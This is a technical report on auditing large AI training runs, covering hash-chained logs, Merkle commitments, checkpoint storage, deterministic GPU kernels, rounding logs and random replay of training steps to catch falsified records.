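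After a crash, the trainer goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. If the last checkpoint was at step 1,000 and the crash came at step 1,040, the chips run those 40 steps twice. The final chain contains only the second attempt, but the record should keep the first attempt and mark it as abandoned. Otherwise the compute total would be too low, and a trainer could repeat a stretch of training many times and report only the result it preferred.

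A restart must also restore the whole state. If the weights are restored but the optimiser's running averages restart from zero, the next update will differ from the one that f requires. Miles guards against one form of this mistake by not resuming when the optimiser files are missing.

The trainer can handle restarts by cutting the run into closed segments. Each segment has one specification, a starting state and a final state, and its starting state must match one already in the record. An auditor can then check a segment without knowing what happened in the others. The main drawback is storage. RadixArk puts the optimiser state, including a full-precision copy of the weights, at 12 bytes per weight, which comes to about 4.9 terabytes for a model with 405 billion weights. Keeping one such state for each of Meta's 466 interruptions would take about 2.3 petabytes.

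Occasionally a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error, and the run continues. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would happen roughly 100 to 1,000 times in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. An honest trainer's record would contain steps that don't follow f, with no log entry to explain them, and a cheating trainer could blame its own changes on faulty chips. Telling chip errors from deliberate changes is still an open problem, so an auditor who finds one bad step should probably check more steps before accusing anyone.

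Staff also change the run on purpose. Meta started with batches of 4 million tokens, moved to 8 million after 252 million tokens and to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. By these round figures, the full run took about 1.15 million steps, but would have taken 975,000 with batches of 16 million throughout. Meta also changed the mix of data, adding more mathematics and non-English text. Later it added more recent web pages, which a commitment made at the start could not have included because Meta had not yet collected them.

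The trainer can record each change as a signed amendment that contains hashes of the old and new specifications, the step at which the change takes effect, the state at that step and a commitment to any new data. Meta's second change of batch size, for example, would have needed an amendment at about step 359,000. The auditor should receive each amendment before that step runs. Otherwise, the trainer could write the specification to match whatever it had already done. Amendments take little computation, but staff would have to file one before making an urgent fix. The trainer should not be able to change limits that a regulator relies on, such as a maximum amount of compute, on its own. A signature can't show why staff made a change, such as whether they altered the data mix because they had found a fault or because they had seen the questions in a forthcoming test.

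### What current proof designs cover

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start their cryptographic design with dense pre-training because it has the simplest graph and later training builds on its result. They leave mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres for later, and say each could be added without a new design.

Proving training steps seems plausible for mixture-of-experts models. The trainer would commit to the router's choices at every step and prove that they followed from its scores. If each token uses K experts, then by one estimate proving a step would take about K times as much computation as for a dense model the size of one expert, plus the computation needed to check the router. The proof must also cover the traffic between chips, which is harder to match to tensors because each token's destination depends on its scores.

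For reinforcement learning, the trainer would also have to commit to the random numbers behind every attempt and prove both that the model produced the logged tokens and that the scores are correct. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with maths and coding tasks that a fixed rule can grade, which avoids having to verify a separate grading model. A proof for these tasks could cover everything from the starting weights to the update, but only if the tasks used no live outside services. A web page returned by a search, for example, would enter the proof as an input that the trainer supplied.

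## Committing to the data, the weights and the order of steps

A specification is useful as evidence only if the trainer can't rewrite it after seeing how the run turned out. The same is true of the dataset, the checkpoints and the logs of choices made along the way. The trainer can fix all of these with hashes, in this order:

1. Before the run, the trainer publishes a commitment to the specification, the starting weights, the dataset, the order of the data and the random seeds.
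2. After each step, or each interval of steps, it adds a signed entry to a log. Each entry contains the hash of the one before.
3. At set times, it sends the latest hash to an outsider.
4. Once the entries are fixed, the auditor chooses which ones to inspect.
5. The trainer hands over the data behind those entries, and the auditor compares it with the hashes.

### Before the run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the trainer publish a single value before training starts:

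h = H( H(specification) ∥ R(dataset) ∥ R(starting weights) )

Here H is a hash function, ∥ joins values end to end, and R is the root of a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose root commits to many items. The specification includes the random seeds, so h also fixes the order of the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a generator takes the seed and the step number and gives the positions of the documents in that step's batch. An auditor with the seed can work out which documents step 40,000 should use before the trainer reaches that step. *OVIG* also fixes the number of steps and the stopping rule, so a hired provider can't stop early and claim that this was the plan.

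Shavit explains why the trainer should make the commitment before the run. To forge a record for a finished model, a trainer needs a false history that ends at that model's weights. Nobody knows those weights before the run, so the trainer can't commit to such a history in advance. He adds that it isn't obvious how to extend this to reinforcement learning. The trainer can at least commit to the tasks and the grading rule beforehand, and hash each batch of attempts before using it.

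Companies also try many settings before a large run, and few would agree to register every experiment. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers explore freely and register a plan only for a run they want verified. The public ledger keeps every plan and its verdict, so a rejected run stays visible. This is sensible for scientific claims, but enforcing a legal limit on compute might also require counting the unregistered experiments.

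### Proving that one item is in the set

If the trainer hashed the whole dataset as one file, an auditor would need the whole file to check a single document. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose the dataset has eight documents, D₁ to D₈. The trainer hashes each one to get eight leaves, h₁ to h₈, and then keeps joining neighbours and hashing the result:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∥ h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈

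h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂ ∥ h₃₄), and likewise h₅₋₈

root = H(h₁₋₄ ∥ h₅₋₈)

To prove that D₃ is in the tree, the trainer gives the auditor D₃ and the hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. The auditor hashes D₃ to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, then with h₁₂ to get h₁₋₄, and then with h₅₋₈ to get a root. If this matches the published root, D₃ was in the dataset when the trainer published the root. A different document could pass only if the trainer had found two inputs with the same hash.

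Doubling the number of documents adds one hash to the proof. A tree with n leaves needs log₂ n hashes, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) notes for a similar tree of training documents. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a proof for one document in a billion takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. The proof reveals the hash of a neighbouring document (h₄ in the example), so each leaf needs a secret random number.

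*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses a Merkle tree in which each leaf covers a document's text, its source, its licence and a hash describing how the trainer prepared it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) instead puts the hash of each checkpoint, or saved set of weights, in a leaf. An auditor who repeats the whole run builds a second tree, and if the two roots match, so do all the checkpoints.

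### Proving that an item is absent

Inclusion proofs are much less helpful for checking whether the trainer left something out. If the trainer doesn't produce a proof for a document, the document may be absent or the trainer may be hiding it. The auditor could read every leaf, or the trainer could build a second tree with the leaves sorted by hash. Suppose a document's hash begins with 58, and the trainer proves that two neighbouring leaves begin with 41 and 73. The document would have to sit between them, so it isn't in the tree. The auditor also needs evidence that the whole tree is sorted, since otherwise the document could be somewhere else.

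Even then, the trainer has shown only that the document is absent from the committed dataset. The run may have used other data. To test for this, the auditor can pick random steps and ask for inclusion proofs for the data in their batches. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that if a trainer used α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks would all miss the extra data with probability

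α⁻Q

For a 99% chance of catching the trainer, the auditor needs 2 checks if the true dataset is ten times the declared one, 7 if it is twice as large and 49 if it is 10% larger. Smaller amounts of hidden data are much harder to catch. If a trainer used undeclared documents in one step out of a million, 49 checks would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding that step.

Hashing whole batches also makes it awkward to search the record for a particular text, so Liu and Sharma store two hashes of each batch. An ordinary hash binds the data to the record, and a fast rolling hash lets a verifier search for a fragment of text.

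### Chaining the steps together

During the run, the trainer adds an entry for each step t:

aₜ = H(aₜ₋₁ ∥ eₜ ∥ t)

where eₜ is the record of the step and a₀ is a hash of the commitment made before training. In Liu and Sharma's system, each record covers the weights and optimiser values before the step, the batch, and the weights and optimiser values afterwards (with a short fingerprint in place of a full hash of the weights). The values after one step must match those before the next, which makes it hard to swap in another model between steps.

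Suppose that after 1,000 steps the trainer wants to change the record of step 500. The change alters a₅₀₀ and every later hash up to a₁₀₀₀. Recomputing these 501 short hashes takes a fraction of a second, so a chain that only the trainer holds does not prevent this. But suppose an outsider received a₆₀₀ when the run reached step 600. The trainer can then no longer change the record of the first 600 steps without contradicting the outsider's copy, although it can still rewrite the record of later steps.

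The trainer can rewrite new entries in its record until the next deposit. Nguyen and colleagues deposit one Merkle root per epoch, which is one pass through the dataset. Large language models often see most of their data only once, so an epoch could last for the whole run, and a fixed interval such as an hour would be better. For snapshots of the weights, Shavit describes a stricter arrangement in which a chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the auditor trusts, and waits for an acknowledgement before continuing. This leaves almost no time for rewriting, but training would stop whenever the server went down.

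A trainer might also keep two chains and show a different one to each regulator. Publishing the hashes where everyone sees the same list prevents this. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which proposes a defence against tampering with training data, mentions a public code repository, a blockchain and Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs of website certificates. A hash published in any of them shows that the record existed by a certain time, but the trainer could have invented the record shortly before.

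### Choosing what to inspect

The auditor should choose which steps to inspect only after the trainer has fixed the entries. Otherwise the trainer can do those steps properly and cheat on the rest. In an example from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, 1% of the steps are false and the auditor inspects 1,000 at random. The chance of missing every false step is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the trainer knew the auditor's choices in advance, the chance would be 100%, however many steps the auditor inspected.

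The trainer also needs to know that the auditor didn't choose the steps after reading the record. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' protocol, the auditor picks a random seed before training and publishes a commitment to it. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last entry of the chain and then reveals the seed. Both sides calculate the list of steps from the seed, so neither could have influenced the choice. Nguyen and colleagues achieve something similar by selecting steps with a public random value that doesn't exist until after the deposit, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

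If the trainer fails to produce the data for a chosen step, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would reject the record rather than draw another step. Srivastava and colleagues likewise treat a refusal to reveal part of the tree within a time limit as a failed audit. If the auditor drew another step each time, a trainer could delete incriminating files and claim to have lost them. The strict rule also fails an honest trainer whose disk breaks, so honest trainers will need backups.

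### How much to store

The hashes take up very little space. For a run like Llama 3.1 405B, with about 1.15 million steps, a chain with a 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature for each step would be about 110 megabytes. The 15.6 trillion training tokens would take about 62 terabytes at 4 bytes each, and the states would need the most storage.

A snapshot of 405 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 810 gigabytes, so snapshots of 100 steps take 81 terabytes, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call modest for a large cluster. An auditor can use these snapshots to repeat a forward pass, but repeating an update requires the full state, including the optimiser's values. Each full state takes about 4.86 terabytes, so 100 of them take 486 terabytes, six times as much as the weights alone.

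Keeping every state of the run would take about 5,600 petabytes, so the trainer has to save states at intervals and regenerate the ones in between. The table assumes 5 seconds per step, roughly the average implied by Meta's figures for chip speed and total compute.

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Average time to regenerate a state on the original cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
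| 1 | 1,150,000 | 5,600 petabytes | None |
| 100 | 11,500 | 56 petabytes | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,150 | 5.6 petabytes | 42 minutes |
| 10,000 | 115 | 0.56 petabytes | 7 hours |

An auditor with a hundredth of the chips would need about a month for the 7-hour job. The trainer can instead regenerate the state and hand it over, and the auditor can compare the state's hash with the one in the chain. A gap of 1,000 steps or more then seems practical, provided that the trainer also keeps the seeds, the position in the data and the details of the software. The regenerated state must match the original bit for bit, or the hashes will differ.

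Finding the first wrong step in a run takes more re-running than regenerating a step whose position is already known. Arun and colleagues save N checkpoints, find the interval that contains the error, re-run it while saving N more, and repeat until they reach a single step. The trainer repeats less than 6% of the run with N = 20, and less than 1.1% with N = 100. For a model with 8 billion weights, they estimate that the checkpoints take a few hundred gigabytes with N = 20 and a few terabytes with N = 100, excluding the optimiser's values.

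The trainer can also save space by deleting the checkpoints that the auditor won't inspect. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, the trainer commits to an epoch's checkpoints before learning which segments the auditor has drawn, then keeps only the checkpoints for those segments. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in tests, but only on tiny models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that spreading a fixed total of draws over the epochs weakens the check, so each epoch should have its own draw, regardless of how many segments the auditor has already inspected.

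Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a similar scheme for large runs, with a new audit seed for each window of steps. The trainer would have to answer the auditor, or at least copy the chosen states elsewhere, before overwriting them, which could leave little time. At 5 seconds per step, a window of 100 steps lasts about 8 minutes.

Deletion also limits later investigations. If a whistleblower comes forward a year after the run, the auditor cannot open deleted states and must rely on whatever the trainer can regenerate. A retention rule could require the trainer to keep the chain, the dataset, the software and a widely spaced set of full states for several years, and let it delete the rest after each draw.

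### What hashing costs

Arun and colleagues hashed models' weights and optimiser values at 32-bit precision on an ordinary processor. This took about 2.5 seconds for a model with a billion weights and about 15 seconds for one with 8 billion. At that rate, one machine would need about 13 minutes to hash the full state of a 405-billion-weight model. But Meta's cluster already splits the state among thousands of chips. If each machine of eight chips hashed an equal share, hashing would take less than a second. That delay would be noticeable if the state were hashed at every step, but negligible if it were hashed every 1,000 steps.

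Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also want the trainer to hash some of the tensors inside each step. They estimate that this would add 0.5–1.5% to the cost of training with well-optimised code, but say the estimate still needs testing on realistic runs. Their calculation covers 35 gigabytes of tensors from 2,048 tokens. A batch of 16 million tokens would produce nearly 8,000 times as much, or about 17 gigabytes per chip if divided among 16,384 chips. At the speed they assume, a chip could hash that in about 0.2 seconds of a 5-second step, so the estimate looks plausible.

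Liu and Sharma measured a complete system that used up to 19% more time and 11% more memory when training a model with 2 billion weights. That overhead is large for a company spending $100 million on a run, and nobody has yet shown how it changes at that scale.

### Signed provenance records

Software companies already use related methods to show where their programs come from. A publisher signs the hash of a file, and users check the signature before running the file. Model signing does the same for a file of weights. A transparency log is a public list of signed statements, and its operator can add entries but can't remove any without being detected. Records of a model's lifecycle add signed statements about the datasets, code and settings used to produce it.

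In *Poisoned Acoustics*, each stage of preparing the data signs its output before the next stage uses it. The training program then checks the dataset's Merkle root and doesn't start training if the root doesn't match, which would happen if an intruder changed even one label after the dataset was signed. This protects an honest trainer from tampering by others, but a dishonest trainer could change the label before signing the dataset, and every signature would be valid.

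The same limit applies to a signed statement about a whole run. Suppose a company signs a statement on 1 March that it trained a model on a certain dataset with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold, and enters it in a public log. The log lets a regulator prove that the statement existed by that date and hasn't been changed since. If the true figure later turns out to be 2 × 10²⁵, the company can't deny what it claimed. But the regulator couldn't have learned from the log that the claimed figure was false. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* makes the same distinction about its own chained training ledger, which it says establishes "record integrity" and not the correctness of the computation.

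Signed records are worth requiring because they take little work to produce. But a trainer with enough time could fabricate a consistent chain of records for a run that never took place, with valid signatures and matching hashes throughout. To check whether the steps happened as recorded, the auditor has to recompute some of them or get evidence from the hardware.

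## Making different devices produce the same numbers

An auditor who recomputes an honestly recorded step may get a different result. The two results usually agree to several digits, but a one-bit difference produces an unrelated hash, so an honest record can fail a hash comparison. Most of these differences arise because computers round after each addition, which makes a sum depend on the order of its terms.

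A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers are therefore 8 apart, and a computer can store 100,000,000 and 100,000,008 but nothing in between. Adding 10⁸, −10⁸ and 1 in two different orders gives two different answers:

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0

In the second line, the computer can't store −99,999,999, so it rounds the result to −10⁸ and the 1 disappears. Most rounding errors are much smaller than this, but one step of a training run like Llama 3.1 405B's contains more than 10¹⁹ additions.

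### Why the order changes

A GPU divides each operation among many blocks of threads that run at the same time. In the backward pass of attention, several blocks calculate parts of the same gradient, and each adds its part to a shared total when it finishes. The finishing order varies from run to run, even on one chip. When *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same backward pass ten times, the largest difference in a gradient value averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for one type of attention and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ for another. Fixing the order reduced the difference to zero.

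The choice of kernel also affects the result. Each number in a matrix product is a long sum, which one kernel may compute in a single block and another may split among several, changing the order of additions. Software libraries choose kernels to suit the chip and the size of the matrices, so a new library version can change the result. Arun and colleagues add that the arrangement of a tensor in memory can also change the order of additions. The same problem occurs in collectives, where the order of a sum depends on the route the numbers take between chips.

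Different types of chip also produce different results, partly because they have different numbers of processors and different amounts of fast memory, so libraries divide the work differently. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi3 also differ in the order in which their circuits add numbers, how they round and how they treat numbers very close to zero. Two vendors' chips can therefore produce different results even when they run the same program.

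These differences grow because each step starts from the result of the one before. If each step enlarged a difference by 0.1%, a difference of one part in ten million would grow about 22,000-fold over 10,000 steps, to 0.2%. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seeds and deterministic settings. Each type gave identical results on every run, but the weights from different types moved further apart as training went on. The finished models had similar overall accuracy but often made different predictions.

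### Using the same chips and software

The most direct solution is for the auditor to use the trainer's type of chip and software, with kernels that always add in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the cost for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s:

| Length of text (tokens) | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
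| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Matrix multiplication accounted for only about 0.8 percentage points, and the collectives added almost nothing. Matrix multiplication is easy to make deterministic because large batches give a GPU enough separate sums to keep it busy, so the GPU rarely needs to split one sum among several blocks.

Most of the extra time came from attention's backward pass. The usual way to make it deterministic is to have the blocks add their parts in a fixed order, but blocks that finish early then have to wait. Qiang and colleagues found that this reduced the speed of the backward pass in FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, by up to 37.9%. They reduced the waiting by staggering the work. With four blocks and four totals, for example, block 1 starts on total 1, block 2 on total 2 and so on, and each block then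 moves to the next total. No two blocks need the same total at once, and the order of additions to each total stays fixed. This and a related schedule made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast and sped up whole layers by about 5% on average. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, say this matches their experience of training on thousands of GPUs.

Achanta (2026), in *FoldAttention*, avoids the waiting altogether. Each block rounds its contribution to a whole number of small units before adding it, and computers add whole numbers exactly in any order. Let g₁, g₂, ... be the contributions, and let B be a power of two that is at least as large as the sum of their sizes. Then

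total = (round(αg₁) + round(αg₂) + ...) / α, where α = 2ᵇ / B

and b sets the precision. With B = 1 and b = 4, α is 16. Contributions of 0.30, 0.45 and −0.20 become 5, 7 and −3, which add up to 9 in any order, and 9/16 is 0.5625. The exact answer is 0.55, but the real kernel uses b = 30, so its errors are far smaller. The kernel also has to work out B before the additions begin, which it does from the largest values in the input tensors.

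In Achanta's tests, the time per training step for a 1-billion-weight Llama was within 0.5% of the time with ordinary kernels, and three runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights. If this holds up at scale, attention will no longer be the main reason deterministic training is slower. However, Achanta tested the kernel on only one H100, and it doesn't yet support NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. It also doesn't make different types of chip produce the same numbers, because each chip still computes the contributions with its own matrix arithmetic.

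Tensor parallelism, which splits a layer's matrices among chips, may be harder. The chips in each group have to add up their partial results in every layer, and the test on eight H100s didn't include these sums. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fast method of adding them stopped being repeatable for tensors above 128 megabytes, and that the repeatable settings cut the bandwidth between chips by 64% or 89%. They estimate that the better setting could add 6–10% to the time per step, but expect the effect to be small in practice because chips can calculate while they communicate. They have not tested this on a full training step.

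In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, one of these tensors takes 67 megabytes for 2,048 tokens and 268 megabytes for 8,192. A trainer could therefore stay below the limit by processing fewer tokens at a time, though this would probably slow training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead propose a custom routine that adds numbers in a fixed order, which seems feasible because the chips in a group and the sizes of their messages stay the same throughout a run.

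Reinforcement learning also needs repeatable text generation, which adds more overhead. A generation program handles many requests together, and the number of requests can change how it divides each sum. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes kernels that avoid this. They gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Engineers later cut the overhead to about 34%. A newer system, LLM-42, enforces determinism only for requests that need it, so its overhead depends on the share of requests that do.

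The main drawback of using identical chips is that the auditor has to get hold of them. Companies replace their chips every few years, so an auditor who might want to re-run a step later should keep a few of the old ones, along with the old software.

### Fixing the order on every chip

Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that adds numbers in the same order on different chips. Each number in a matrix product is a sum

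Cᵢⱼ = Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ + ... + AᵢₖBₖⱼ

RepOps can calculate different entries of C at the same time, but it always adds the terms of each entry from left to right. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines.

This is much slower than the standard software. Arun and colleagues report an overhead below 30% for large matrices in their introduction, but their benchmarks show about 35% on the T4 GPU and 60–70% on the RTX 3090. For small matrices, the overhead is around 200%. Training a 1-billion-weight Llama took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the older and smaller T4.

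All these tests used 32-bit arithmetic on single NVIDIA GPUs. Large runs mostly use 16-bit arithmetic on special matrix circuits, and software can't change the order in which those circuits add. RepOps therefore can't use them, so its overhead on a large run would probably be much more than 67%. RepOps also doesn't yet cover sums across several chips.

The library may still be useful for smaller jobs. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes the library's use in Judge, the company's product for checking evaluations of AI models. The developers also have a demonstration in which some Llama models give the same results on a CPU and a GPU.

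An auditor whose chips come from a different vendor could instead imitate the trainer's chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest writing a compact description of each chip's arithmetic and generating a matching checker from it. Imitating a whole training step would be very slow, but an auditor could check a few numbers this way on any computer. Engineers currently have to build each chip's checker by hand, and it isn't clear how many tests they would need to show that it matches the real hardware.

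### Recording the rounding decisions

In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the trainer and auditor can use different GPUs, but both calculate with more digits than the model needs. In their experiments, each layer ran in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded its output to 32 bits. The GPUs' results differed only in the last few digits, which rounding usually removed.

Rounding to a shorter format doesn't remove small differences between devices' results when those results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the halfway point between two numbers that the shorter format can store. Suppose the trainer and the auditor both round to two decimal places, so that 2.345 is a boundary. The trainer's chip calculates 2.3451 and rounds up to 2.35, while the auditor's calculates 2.3449 and rounds down to 2.34. Rounding has increased the difference from 0.0002 to 0.01.

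The trainer can prevent this by logging that it rounded up, so that the auditor does the same. But copying every rounding direction would cause new errors. If the trainer had calculated 2.3401, it would have rounded down to 2.34. An auditor who calculated 2.3399 and also rounded down would get 2.33. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when the calculated value is far from the nearest number it can store, for example by more than 0.0025. Otherwise it logs "ignore", and the auditor rounds normally.

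With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on all three types of GPU for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. With prototype code, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that the differences between chips will always stay within the extra digits. They also argue that RepOps suits low-precision training better. But RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic so far, so neither method has been shown to work for the 16-bit arithmetic used in large runs.

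The log is also very large. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte, but a single GPT-2 step on 512 tokens still produced about 20 megabytes after compression. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers of width 16,384, compared with GPT-2's 12 layers of width 768, so it produces roughly 224 times as many numbers per token. At that rate, the log would take about 140 terabytes for a step on 16 million tokens and about 140 exabytes for the whole run, about 24 times as much as saving every state would take. A trainer whose own chips give repeatable results could instead re-run the steps that the auditor selects and write logs only for those.

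Almost all of the log is unnecessary. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, and none when both the trainer and the auditor rounded to 27 bits instead of 32. If the trainer could predict which values would need correcting, it could log only those and the log would be tiny, but nobody yet knows how to predict them reliably.

The log also gives the trainer some control over the result. If 20 values in a step could round either way, the step has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible results, and a trainer who knew the auditor's type of chip could choose among them. Srivastava and colleagues think this is unlikely to do much harm, because the trainer must still use the right data and settings. They also found that rounding differences between chips changed the model much less than shuffling the data did. But they don't establish what a trainer could achieve by choosing carefully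 over a whole run. The auditor should therefore follow a logged rounding direction only if its own value is also near a boundary, and investigate any step with an unusual number of corrections.

### Accepting small differences

The auditor could also accept any result that is close enough. For each weight, the test would be

|recorded value − recomputed value| ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. The trainer can then use its normal kernels at full speed. The tolerance has to be at least as large as the differences between honest runs, and any false record that stays within it will pass.

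A meaningful change to the data can fall within a small tolerance. Suppose the auditor accepts differences of up to 1% of the update in each step. In a batch of 16 million tokens, a document of 1,000 tokens makes up about 0.006%, so replacing it with another document would usually change the update by much less than 1%. Errors can also accumulate, because the tolerance applies to each step separately. If each weight may differ by up to one millionth per step, false changes in the same direction could move a weight by more than 1 over 1.15 million steps without failing any check.

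Srivastava and colleagues note that researchers have shown a trainer can forge records that pass checks based on the distance between weights. An auditor should therefore treat a close match as a reason not to investigate further for now, rather than as proof that the record is true. The auditor can use a smaller tolerance when comparing the outputs of single operations, because legitimate differences have had little chance to grow. The auditor can also look for differences that mostly point in the same direction, since rounding errors should be roughly balanced between directions.

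Tolerances also rule out ordinary hashes, so the trainer has to keep the weights themselves and show them to the auditor. For GPT-2, storing them takes 2.78 gigabytes per step, about 140 times as much as the rounding log. Some checks of finished models use special hashes that allow for small differences, but Gensyn argues that these would fail for training because the differences grow too large. That is a good reason not to compare the ends of two long runs, but an auditor who starts each check from a recorded state only has to allow for differences that arise after it.

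The table compares the four methods.

| Method | Hardware the auditor needs | Measured cost | Largest training test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic kernels | Same chips and software as the trainer | 1.6–8.2% more time | 7 billion weights, 8 GPUs |
| Fixed order (RepOps) | Any supported chip with standard 32-bit arithmetic | 67–374% more time for a 1-billion-weight model | 1 billion weights, 1 GPU |
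| Rounding log | A different type of GPU | 20–40% more time for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor, plus a large log | 117 million weights, 1 GPU |
| Tolerance | Any chip that gives close enough results | No slower training, but the trainer must store and share full weights | 117 million weights (storage comparison only) |

Deterministic kernels are the most realistic choice for a large run. The tests of RepOps and the rounding log used only NVIDIA GPUs, so they don't show that an auditor could use either to check a run on AMD's chips, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. For runs on those chips, the auditor should plan to use the same type of chip as the trainer.

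### When a chip makes a mistake

Deterministic software can't prevent silent data corruption, the unreported chip errors that occasionally affect a training run. The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. In the 32-bit number 0.5, changing the last bit adds about 0.00000006, while changing one of the bits that set the scale gives 1.7 × 10³⁸. A very large error will probably disrupt training and be noticed, but a small one can enter the weights undetected. If an auditor later re-runs the step on a working chip, the mismatch looks the same as one caused by a deliberate change.

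Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. Training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips for about 67 days would take 26 million chip-hours and so produce about 260 to 2,600 errors. This is somewhat more than their rough estimate for a run of that size. If each error affected a different step, an auditor who re-ran 1,000 random steps out of 1.15 million would have a 20% to 90% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who rejected a run after a single mismatch would therefore often reject honest trainers.

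Further evidence can help to separate a fault from a deliberate change:

- **Repeating the step on the original chip.** A chip with a permanent defect may make the same mistake again, which supports the trainer's explanation. A temporary fault won't recur, so a correct result doesn't prove that the trainer cheated.
- **Finding where the error began.** A fault should start in one operation on one chip, and the later operations should follow correctly from the wrong number. Several unrelated errors in one step would be much harder to explain.
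- **Checking maintenance logs.** Overheating, memory errors or a failed test on the same chip around the same time make a fault more likely, especially if the trainer committed to the logs before the auditor chose which steps to check.
- **Looking for a pattern.** Faults should be unrelated to the content of the data. Mismatches that keep affecting the same documents or the same part of the model suggest a purpose.

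Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that researchers need better measurements of how often and in what ways current chips fail before they can design statistical tests for deliberate changes disguised as faults. Until then, the auditor and trainer could agree in advance on how many unexplained mismatches to allow, based on the failure rate of the trainer's chips. This would limit how many steps the trainer could falsify, but even a few false steps might matter if the trainer claims it never used a particular document.

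The trainer can reduce unexplained mismatches by repeating a sample of operations on a second chip during the run. If both chips are the same type, deterministic kernels remove the ordinary rounding differences that could hide small faults, so any remaining difference points to a fault. The trainer can then go back to the last good checkpoint and replace the faulty chip.

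## Checking a record by re-running some of its steps

An auditor who can reproduce the trainer's arithmetic can check any recorded step by running it again. Once the trainer has committed to the record, the auditor picks a step i at random and receives the state Sᵢ and the batch Bᵢ. The auditor checks both against their recorded hashes, runs f once, and compares the hash of the result with the recorded hash of Sᵢ₊₁. If the hashes differ, either the trainer falsified the step or a chip malfunctioned.

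Each check covers only one step. Suppose the trainer adds undeclared documents to the batch at step 500. Every later state is then wrong, but each step from 501 onwards still correctly applies f to the state recorded before it. In *ReplayAudit*, a system for auditing a hired provider's fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) warn that an auditor who checks single steps can catch only the original false step.

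### The chance of catching a false step

Suppose the auditor replays each step with probability q. A false step then escapes with probability 1 − q, and m false steps all escape with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

The table gives the chance that every false step escapes.

| Share of steps replayed | 1 false step | 10 | 100 | 459 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
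| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 63% | 37% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 1% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

When q is small, the chance of catching the trainer depends almost entirely on q times m, the expected number of false steps among those replayed. This number needs to be about 4.6 for a 99% chance, so an auditor who replays 1% of the steps has that chance if 459 steps are false. In a run of 1.15 million steps, like Llama 3.1 405B's, 459 steps are only 0.04%, so replaying 1% is a fairly strict test.

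If the auditor instead draws exactly s different steps out of N, the chance of catching at least one false step is

1 − C(N − m, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a job of 200 steps with 10 replayed, Xia and colleagues calculate a chance of 5.0% with one false step, 22.8% with five and 40.9% with ten. The simpler formula gives 5.0%, 22.6% and 40.1%, and the gap shrinks further for longer runs.

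### How many false steps would matter

To use 10% more compute than it declared by doing twice the declared work in some steps, a trainer would have to falsify 115,000 of the 1.15 million steps. An auditor who replayed a random 0.01% of the steps would miss all the falsified ones about once in 100,000 audits. However, one recorded step could stand in for a long stretch of unrecorded training, so the auditor should also check every step with an unusually large change in the weights.

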